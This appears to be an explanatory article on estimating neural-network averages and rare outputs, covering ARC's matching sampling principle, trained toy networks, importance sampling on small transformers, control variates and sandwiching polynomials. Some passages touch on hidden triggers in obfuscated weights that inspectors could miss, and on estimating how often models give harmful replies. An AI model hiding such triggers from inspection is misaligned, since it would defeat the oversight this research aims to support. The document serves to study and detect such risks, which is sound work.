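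If the network then applies a ReLU to f, the true mean is 0.203. Treating f as Gaussian gives 0.399. Adding the fourth-cumulant correction gives −0.90, which is impossible for an output that is never negative, and adding the sixth as well gives about 81. Here the largest cumulants are of high order, and including more of them makes the estimate worse.

The function is still simple because it has only one nonzero Hermite coefficient. An estimator given this information could calculate the mean directly. The Alignment Research Center calls such information "advice" and hopes a training program can update it at every gradient step.

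### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture about how much such advice can help. It treats the network as a function of two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The estimator receives the weights, the context, an explanation and a tolerance ε, and must estimate the network's average output over x.

The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than a constant times the weights themselves, for which three conditions hold:

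1. The estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the output's variance, with both averaged over random contexts. This is the error of 1/ε² random samples.
3. The estimate is mechanistic.

Without the context, the explanation could just contain the answer. With a 100-bit context, it would have to list 2¹⁰⁰ answers, which is too many to write down, so it has to describe something general about the network. The estimator only needs to be accurate on average over contexts, because a single context could encode an arbitrarily difficult program.

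ARC argues for the principle with an example. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a simple calculation from its structure gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC reasons that such a difference must have a cause, perhaps that several gates share inputs. For example, a calculation that treats (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that both are true, but the correct probability is 1/8. An explanation could point out that they share x₂.

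Or suppose that only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. Given an explanation that identifies the ten bits, the estimator could check every setting. If it had time for only 512, it could count half of the rest as 1s, and its squared error would be similar to that of 512 random samples, or slightly smaller. Cases like this are why ARC conjectures only that, in general, estimators can match sampling. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

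An explanation may exist but be impossible to find. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm. This algorithm receives the same random initial weights and training examples, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and builds the explanation as the network trains. The error is averaged over training runs as well as contexts. If explaining takes as much compute as training, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

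Cryptography gives a reason to watch training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. If a network's weights were obfuscated like this, its triggers could be invisible to anyone examining the weights. But an observer who had watched the network learn would know how each part arose. This approach doesn't help with a network whose training nobody recorded.

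The estimator also doesn't have to verify the explanation. In ARC's example, a training method tries many candidate networks and keeps one with an unusual average output. The explaining algorithm can report that this happened, but may have no short way to prove it. A version with verifiable explanations would multiply the estimator's allowed time by the number of weights, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical.

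One idea is that the explanation could be a compressed description of the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reasons that any structure that could mislead an estimator should also make the weights easier to compress. An estimator that works for typical incompressible networks could then work on the compressed version. ARC has since said that the idea probably needs modification. If a network begins by applying a one-way function to its own weights, the useful thing to compress may be the function's output rather than the weights.

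### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at trained networks uses a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, gradient descent trains the second layer's weights, and another activation function follows. The estimator must be accurate for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer.

Let f again be the number entering the final activation function. ARC approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs, possibly of high degree, and expresses the cumulants of f in terms of its Hermite coefficients. The coefficients of degree d form a tensor, which is an array with d indices. Each cumulant is an infinite sum, and each term comes from multiplying copies of these tensors and summing over shared indices.

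For a polynomial with only degree-two terms, the formula is short. Suppose f is the sum of Aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j, minus its mean, where A is a symmetric matrix. For k of at least 2, the k-th cumulant is

κₖ = 2^(k−1) (k−1)! tr(Aᵏ),

where tr(Aᵏ) links k copies of A in a loop. If we scale f to have variance 1, the fourth cumulant is 12 when A has a single nonzero eigenvalue, but only 0.12 when it has 100 equal ones. The higher cumulants are therefore large only if the weight is concentrated in a few directions.

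ARC's method is to get the coefficient tensors from the explanation and then add up the infinite sum. For the first step, ARC finds that the explanation is large enough to hold all the tensors the method needs as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and believes that an algorithm can learn them during training. ARC had only partly solved the second step in 2025. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. Otherwise, it has to identify which terms are negligible. ARC plans to drop a term once the calculation produces a tensor with a small operator norm, which measures how much the tensor can stretch a vector. In the degree-two example, this would drop the long loops when the weight is spread over many directions.

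Even a complete solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and an untrained first layer. ARC also warns that the algorithm may be so complex that it is slower than sampling in practice.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The principle rests on the broader idea that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Wu's thesis traces this idea to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Eric Neyman of ARC turned it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange the set of all 3n-bit strings.

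A circuit has a match when an input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in n zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a match. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,000 matches, and the chance of having none is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Neyman's conjecture is that some fast checking algorithm accepts a short explanation for every circuit with no matches, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The second requirement rules out a checker that accepts everything.

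Disproving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, a checker could settle the question exactly. Evidence against the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) program is therefore more likely to come from practical failure. An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The researcher also calls the ideas about structure half-baked.

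However, a single failure is weak evidence. ARC says that if an estimator does worse than sampling when given an explanation, the explanation must have been incomplete. "Mechanistic" also has no formal definition, so it would be hard to show that no suitable estimator exists for some network. The most informative tests use small networks for which researchers have plenty of time to find an explanation and can measure the error directly.

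### Small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most read a list of random numbers one at a time, updating a few hidden ReLU neurons at each step, and then give the position of the second-largest number. The task is to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
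|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Does not match sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs into regions where the network is linear and checked each region. This gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so for the 32-parameter network ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

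The 432-parameter network is too large to check region by region. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons approximately compute, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one recent number left out. This led to a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other neurons in the original network have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and it has issued a public challenge to do so.

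Readers on the forum LessWrong have made some progress. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, one reader approximated the activity of four neurons from the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, but the reader had not examined most of the other neurons. Another reader worked out which neurons are active after each large input, which reduces the remaining steps to a single linear map. When someone asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, with correlations deduced from the weights, the reader posted code but was unsure whether it did what was asked. Nobody in the discussion compared these approaches with sampling.

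An explanation passes surprise accounting, ARC's stricter test, if training could plausibly account for every lucky fact in it. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients and about 22 for two near-exact matches between coefficients. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly how much optimization training supplied. A region-by-region explanation of a much deeper network would fail this test, because it would need far more bits than the weights contain.

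### Rare outputs of small transformers

Language models are too complicated for these exact methods, so researchers have combined sampling with simpler assumptions about the network. Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating how often a transformer gives a chosen token the highest score when the input tokens are drawn independently from a known distribution. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code and Spanish words. The target probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method could use about 65,536 runs of the model. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion runs.

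Two methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target more likely, then give each success a weight equal to its original probability divided by its new one:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's score. It makes helpful tokens more likely but still chooses every position independently.
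- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that give the target a high score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that work together.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the final activations on 65,536 inputs and splits each into a part along one important direction and an uncorrelated remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and counts how many produce the target.
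- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a Gaussian-like formula to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The average results were:

| Layers | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
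| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but its estimates were still rough. Always estimating 11 times too high, or always 3.8 times too low, would give the same loss of 1.48.

ITGIS comes close to a degree-one method, since it scores each token separately. It had the lowest loss on the one-layer model but fell behind MHIS as the models got deeper. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which linear approximations miss. The gap was largest on a patterned prompt designed to test in-context learning, where ITGIS had a loss of 2.30 on the four-layer model and MHIS had a loss of 0.55. On Spanish words, however, ITGIS still did better than MHIS at four layers.

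QLD makes two parts of an activation uncorrelated and then treats them as independent, which ignores any higher-order dependence between them. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss fell but leveled off above that of importance sampling, so the independence assumption must have caused much of the error.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling requires finding an input that produces the event. For a model that computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256, finding an input with a particular output is practically impossible, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Training it to reduce an estimate based on activations could lower the risk even when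 no search finds a bad input.

The ranking depends partly on how one treats estimates of zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which would make the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these probabilities in real use, so they scored unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero. They also tested GA-AMLS, another method that works on the final activations.

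GA-AMLS breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with activations drawn from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution, discards those furthest from producing the target, makes varied copies of the rest and repeats with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. For example, keeping one tenth in each of nine rounds would give 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD and both importance samplers on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The activations that GA-AMLS samples may not correspond to any actual text. Also, at a probability of 10⁻⁹, the reference value has a standard error of about 48%.

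Later work has moved to larger models and longer outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model's randomly sampled replies to a fixed prompt are harmful. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, importance sampling with 1,000 replies gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary replies for most prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model but repeatedly shifts effort toward partly written replies that seem likely to lead to the rare event, using the model's internal activity to identify them. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

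Methods that estimate a rare event's probability in stages need a measurable quantity that changes as inputs get closer to the event. If a network's score rises with each of the 20 trigger bits, a splitting method can advance a few bits at a time and estimate the one-in-a-million rate from a few thousand runs. If nothing measurable changes until all 20 bits are on, the method has no intermediate stages to use and does no better than ordinary sampling.

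## Checking and correcting an estimate

The guarantees for cumulant propagation hold on average over random networks, so an estimated average for a particular network needs a direct check. Most checks need only a few thousand runs of the network, and the same runs can also be used to correct the estimate. For some simple functions, a pair of polynomials gives a guaranteed bound.

### Comparing with a modest sample

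The check that needs the least computation is to run the network on N random inputs and compare the average output with the estimate. It helps to divide the difference by the output's standard deviation, which can be calculated from the same runs. On this scale, the sample average has a standard error of 1/√N. With 10,000 runs this is 0.01, so a difference of 0.05 almost certainly means that the estimate is wrong, while a difference of 0.01 could be chance.

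Stating an estimate's error as a percentage of the mean can be misleading. In random ReLU networks with 32 layers, variance makes up only about 4% of the output's mean square, so an estimate within 1% of the true mean is typically no more accurate than the average of about 400 random runs.

If the network has many outputs, we can average the squared differences between the analytic and sampled estimates over all outputs and subtract 1/N, the part that comes from sampling. The remainder estimates the analytic method's squared error. In *Competing with Sampling by Moment Propagation* (2026), hyojun_kwon uses this calculation to decide how much weight to give the analytic answer.

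A modest sample can't confirm very high accuracy. 504aldo's final Phase 2 estimates were about as accurate as 3.7 million random runs, so 10,000 runs would reveal only a large error. Rare events are also hard to check, because a modest sample usually contains none. We can lower the threshold until the event occurs in about 1% of runs and check the estimate there, but estimates further into the tail could still be wrong.

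### Raising the order

The next check is to repeat the calculation with one more order of cumulants or one higher polynomial degree. If the method is converging, the change in the estimate is close to the error of the lower-order estimate, and adding another order or degree should change it much less.

This check can be uninformative for deep networks. *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, hyojun_kwon's summary of the same work, reports that going from second to third order in ARC's algorithm reduced the error 55-fold with 8 layers and 8-fold with 16, but hardly at all with 32. At 32 layers the two estimates are about equally wrong, so comparing them wouldn't show how far either is from the truth.

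A series that appears to settle may be asymptotic, in which case adding more terms eventually makes the estimate worse. The usual rule is to stop near the smallest term, whose size roughly indicates the remaining error.

Two successive orders can give the same wrong estimate. For the ReLU of a product of four Gaussians, the second- and third-order estimates are identical and almost twice the true mean.

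Refining only one part of a calculation is a poor test, because errors in different parts may cancel. In hyojun_kwon's tests, substituting only the true variances made the final error about ten times as large. With a learned correction to the means in place, replacing the whole covariance matrix reduced the error by 32%.

In *Measuring the ceiling of a method class*, trim_qewas decides which ideas are worth pursuing by giving an estimator the true value of one internal quantity and treating the result as an upper bound on what any improvement to that quantity could achieve. Each test took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and together the tests ruled out 54 families of methods. But the bound is reliable only if the removed error had not been canceling another error.

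### Shifting the inputs and changing the networks

An estimate that passes these checks may still fail on other inputs, as the 20-bit trigger showed, so we should repeat the comparison under a different input distribution. For a ReLU network without biases, changing the mean of the inputs or correlating them is more informative than rescaling them. Multiplying every input by a positive constant is a useless test because it scales the true mean and the propagated estimate by the same factor.

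If a polynomial is fitted under standard Gaussian inputs and the mean of the inputs then moves by a distance m, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound used for the trigger limits the error in the new average to e^(m²/2) times the polynomial's root-mean-square error. This factor is 1.65 for m = 1 and 90 for m = 3. If the root-mean-square error is 0.001, the estimated average is still accurate to within 0.002 after a shift of one standard deviation, but could be off by 0.09 after a shift of three.

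A method with fitted constants also needs testing on networks that were not used to fit them. In one of hyojun_kwon's experiments, a new way of choosing inputs reduced the error by 14% on the three random seeds used for tuning, but by only 3% on new seeds, which was not statistically significant. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, kaileh57 found settings for skipping inactive neurons that improved results on the development networks but worsened them on 24 new ones.

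Some contest entries may have been fitted to the specific public networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. To avoid this with a single trained network, one could train several copies from different random starts and tune the constants on only some of them.

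### Sampling only what the polynomial misses

If a polynomial p approximates the network f and we know its mean exactly, we can use sampling to estimate only the difference between them. The estimate is

E[p] + the average of f(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ) over N random inputs.

Statisticians call p a control variate. The expected value of this estimate is E[p] + E[f] − E[p] = E[f], so it is unbiased however badly p approximates f. Its variance is Var(f − p)/N. If p is the truncated expansion of f, the variance is the weight above the cutoff degree divided by N.

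For three-bit majority, the degree-one part (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 has mean 0 and accounts for three quarters of the variance. Subtracting it reduces the variance per run from 1 to 0.25, so we need a quarter as many runs for the same accuracy. For a ReLU of one Gaussian input, subtracting a quadratic leaves 3.3% of the variance, so we need about one-thirtieth as many runs. For three-bit parity, no polynomial of degree two or less reduces the variance, but using one doesn't introduce bias.

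*A bet on a floor, filed before the reveal* includes a computer-checked proof that the best control variate is a projection. For polynomials of degree at most k, when the input bits are uniformly random, this projection is the truncated Fourier expansion.

We can adjust the sampled inputs so that their average is exactly zero and their covariance matrix is exactly the identity. Every polynomial of degree two then has the correct average over the sample, so we get the benefit of every quadratic control without fitting one, and only higher degrees contribute error. The adjustment makes the inputs slightly dependent on each other, so it can introduce a small bias. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that matching the covariance reduced the error 2.1-fold on the 32-layer networks.

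A control variate helps less when the inputs are chosen this carefully. The census describes a linear control that reduced the error 1.42-fold with ordinary random inputs but only 1.04-fold with evenly spread ones. It also reports kaileh57's proof that polynomial controls up to degree five don't improve estimates from the spherical design, because the design already averages those polynomials exactly. Controls based on activations inside the network can still help.

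### Controls inside a deep network

Each run of the network produces activations at every layer, and we can use these as the control. Let A be the average activation vector at some middle layer over our sample, and μ its true mean. If A is above μ in some direction, the output average is probably off in a related direction. Using the same runs, we fit a linear map B from that layer's activations to the final output, then subtract B(A − μ) from the output average.

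We don't know μ, so we approximate it with cumulant propagation. An error of δ in this approximation biases the corrected estimate by Bδ, and taking more samples does not reduce that bias.

The best layer is therefore a compromise between knowing the mean accurately and having activations that predict the final error. At layer 1 we know the mean exactly, but the activations predict little of the error. hyojun_kwon measured a variance reduction of about 1.2-fold there, and *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that another participant got 0.93-fold, a slight increase in variance. hyojun_kwon got a 2.39-fold reduction from a control in the middle of the network, at around layers 5 to 8, using half the samples to fit B and the other half to test it. A control just before the last layer would have given about a 110-fold reduction with the true mean, but with the propagated mean it was worse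 than plain sampling.

Liston, in *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers*, separated the two effects by running the same controls with an approximate mean and with a nearly exact one. These are the reductions in mean squared error on 30 networks with 32 layers:

| Control layer | With approximate mean | With nearly exact mean |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 7.4% | 18.8% |
| 18 | 4.3% | 29.5% |
| 24 | 1.7% | 45.2% |

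Later layers contain more useful information about the final error, but the approximate mean becomes too inaccurate there to make use of that information. The gains are smaller than hyojun_kwon's partly because Liston's inputs already had matched covariances.

Applying only a fraction of the correction limits the bias. Liston shows that the best fraction is the covariance between the correction and the output's sampling error, divided by the correction's variance plus its squared bias. Suppose the correction can remove 80% of the sampling variance but adds a squared bias equal to 20% of that variance. The best fraction is then 0.8, which reduces the mean squared error by 64%. With ten times as many samples, the bias stays the same but the variance falls to a tenth, so the best fraction falls to 0.29 and the reduction to 23%.

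Liston's measurements show the same pattern. With 30,000 samples, applying a tenth of the correction lowered the estimate's error by 8%. With 60,000, applying no correction worked best among the options tested. Training a small recurrent network to predict the error in the approximate mean made the control useful again, and lowered the estimate's error by a further 17% with 30,000 samples and 19% with 60,000.

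The assumed mean should also not depend on the sample it corrects. Some of the inputs to Liston's recurrent network came from the same batch of runs, so its predictions partly followed the batch's random error. This reduced the share of output noise that the control could explain from 67% to 42%. Averaging the predictions over several independent batches would have lowered the final error by another 23%.

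Other results are more modest. Team Puffi's layer-9 control reduced the error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%). When the analytic estimate is already very accurate, sampling may not improve it with a reasonable amount of computation. 504aldo calculated that a control variate would need to reduce the variance 33- to 300-fold to help on the Phase 2 networks, but the best practical one reduced it only 1.5-fold.

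### Blending analytic and sampled estimates

A simpler way to combine two estimates is to take a weighted average. Let A and S be the mean squared errors of the analytic and sampled estimates, and let C be the average product of their errors. With weight w on the analytic estimate, the blend has error

w²A + (1 − w)²S + 2w(1 − w)C,

which is smallest when w = (S − C)/(A + S − 2C).

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* gives a Phase 2 example that blends 75% second-order propagation with 25% sampling. On the 100 test networks, sampling's error was 2.65 times that of propagation. But their errors had a correlation of only 0.038, so they partly canceled, and the blend's error was 24.85% lower than that of propagation alone. The best weight on propagation turned out to be 0.734, and using 0.75, which was fixed in advance, raised the error by only 0.1%.

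In an earlier test on eight of these networks, the gain had appeared to be 32%, which is another reason not to rely on a small set. Choosing the best weight separately for each network, using the right answers, would have reduced the error by only another 1.7%. Blending improves two mediocre estimates with little extra computation, but 504aldo's error on similar networks was less than a hundredth of the blend's.

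### Separating bias from variance

To find out whether more samples would help, we can run the estimator R times on the same network with fresh random inputs. Let M₁ be the average squared error of the individual estimates, and M_R the squared error of their average. The individual estimates contain the full variance v, while their average contains only v/R. Both contain the full squared bias, so

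v = R(M₁ − M_R)/(R − 1), and squared bias = M₁ − v.

M_R overestimates the squared bias. With three repeats, a variance of 1 and a squared bias of 0.1, M_R is 0.43, more than four times the true value. We also need an accurate reference value, usually from a very large sample, because the spread of the repeats measures only the variance.

hyojun_kwon estimated a method's squared bias at about 7 × 10⁻⁷ from runs with different sample sizes. More samples would not reduce this bias, so the method could not have matched some competing entries, which had total errors below 2 × 10⁻⁷.

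A purely analytic estimate gives the same answer every time, so its repeatability is not evidence of its accuracy. Liston started with an analytic estimate that had a mean squared error of about 1.09 × 10⁻⁵. Replacing its final answer with an average over 6,144 random inputs added sampling noise but lowered the error to 6.7 × 10⁻⁶.

### Guaranteed bounds from sandwiching polynomials

All of these checks concern particular input distributions. Sandwiching polynomials give a bound that holds for many distributions at once. Suppose we find two polynomials of degree at most k with

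p(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ q(x) for every input x.

If polynomials p and q of degree at most k satisfy p ≤ f ≤ q at every input, the mean of f lies between the means of p and q under every input distribution. The means of p and q depend only on the distribution's moments up to degree k. So if those moments match the uniform distribution's, p and q have the same means as under uniform inputs, even if the inputs depend on each other in complicated ways.

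For three-bit majority, we can use

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)/2 ≤ majority ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1)/2.

If each bit has mean 0, the mean of majority must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Also requiring every pair of bits to be independent doesn't narrow this range, because the mean is still −0.5 when the bits always multiply to +1 and 0.5 when they always multiply to −1. For the parity of n bits, polynomials of degree below n can't do better than the trivial bounds of −1 and 1.

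If the moments match only approximately, the range widens. When every parity up to degree k has an average within δ of 0, the mean of each bounding polynomial can move by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of its nonconstant coefficients. This sum is 1.5 for the majority bounds, so bits with means between −0.01 and 0.01 give a range from −0.515 to 0.515. Conversely, if matching low-order moments fixes a function's mean to within some error, then sandwiching polynomials exist that prove it, by a theorem of Bazzi cited in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022).

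The best-known result of this kind is Braverman's theorem, about circuits of AND and OR gates with s gates in d layers. It says that the circuit's mean changes by at most ε when we replace uniform bits with any distribution in which every group of k bits is uniform and independent, where

k = (log(s/ε))^O(d²).

*On Polynomial Approximations to AC^0* (2016) describes a later improvement of the exponent to O(d). So in principle, low-order moments determine the average output of any small, shallow circuit, even when its inputs have high-order dependence.

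The formulas are much less useful for circuits of realistic size. If the unknown constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, then for 1,000 gates in two layers and an error of 0.01, the original formula gives k of about 76,000 and the improved one about 276. With 256 input bits, both exceed the number of inputs, so the theorem would require the whole input to be uniform.

Large coefficients are another obstacle, because we can only estimate the moments of real data and large coefficients would magnify even small errors in them. *BQP and the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2009) explains that Braverman's proof combines the truncated Fourier expansion of Linial, Mansour and Nisan with a method that replaces each OR gate by a product of random linear functions. Both methods produce polynomials with a huge number of terms and no reasonable limit on the size of their coefficients.

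The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, since small constant-depth circuits can't always compute even a single threshold unit. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) proves a similar result for functions of several threshold units, which covers a network with one hidden layer of them. For a deep network with given weights, we would have to find the polynomials ourselves. Each inequality must hold at every input (2²⁵⁶ of them for a network with 256 input bits), so a small average error isn't enough.

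Researchers have had more success with simpler functions. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) describes how to use sandwiching polynomials, which bound a function from above and below, when a learner has labeled examples from one distribution and only unlabeled examples from another. The learner either accepts the new distribution, with a guarantee of nearly optimal accuracy, or rejects it after detecting a harmful shift. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) does this by comparing low-degree moments, and requires the mean squared gap between the upper and lower polynomials to be small. A small average gap would ensure only that some low-degree polynomial works on the new distribution, and the learner couldn't identify it without labels from that distribution.
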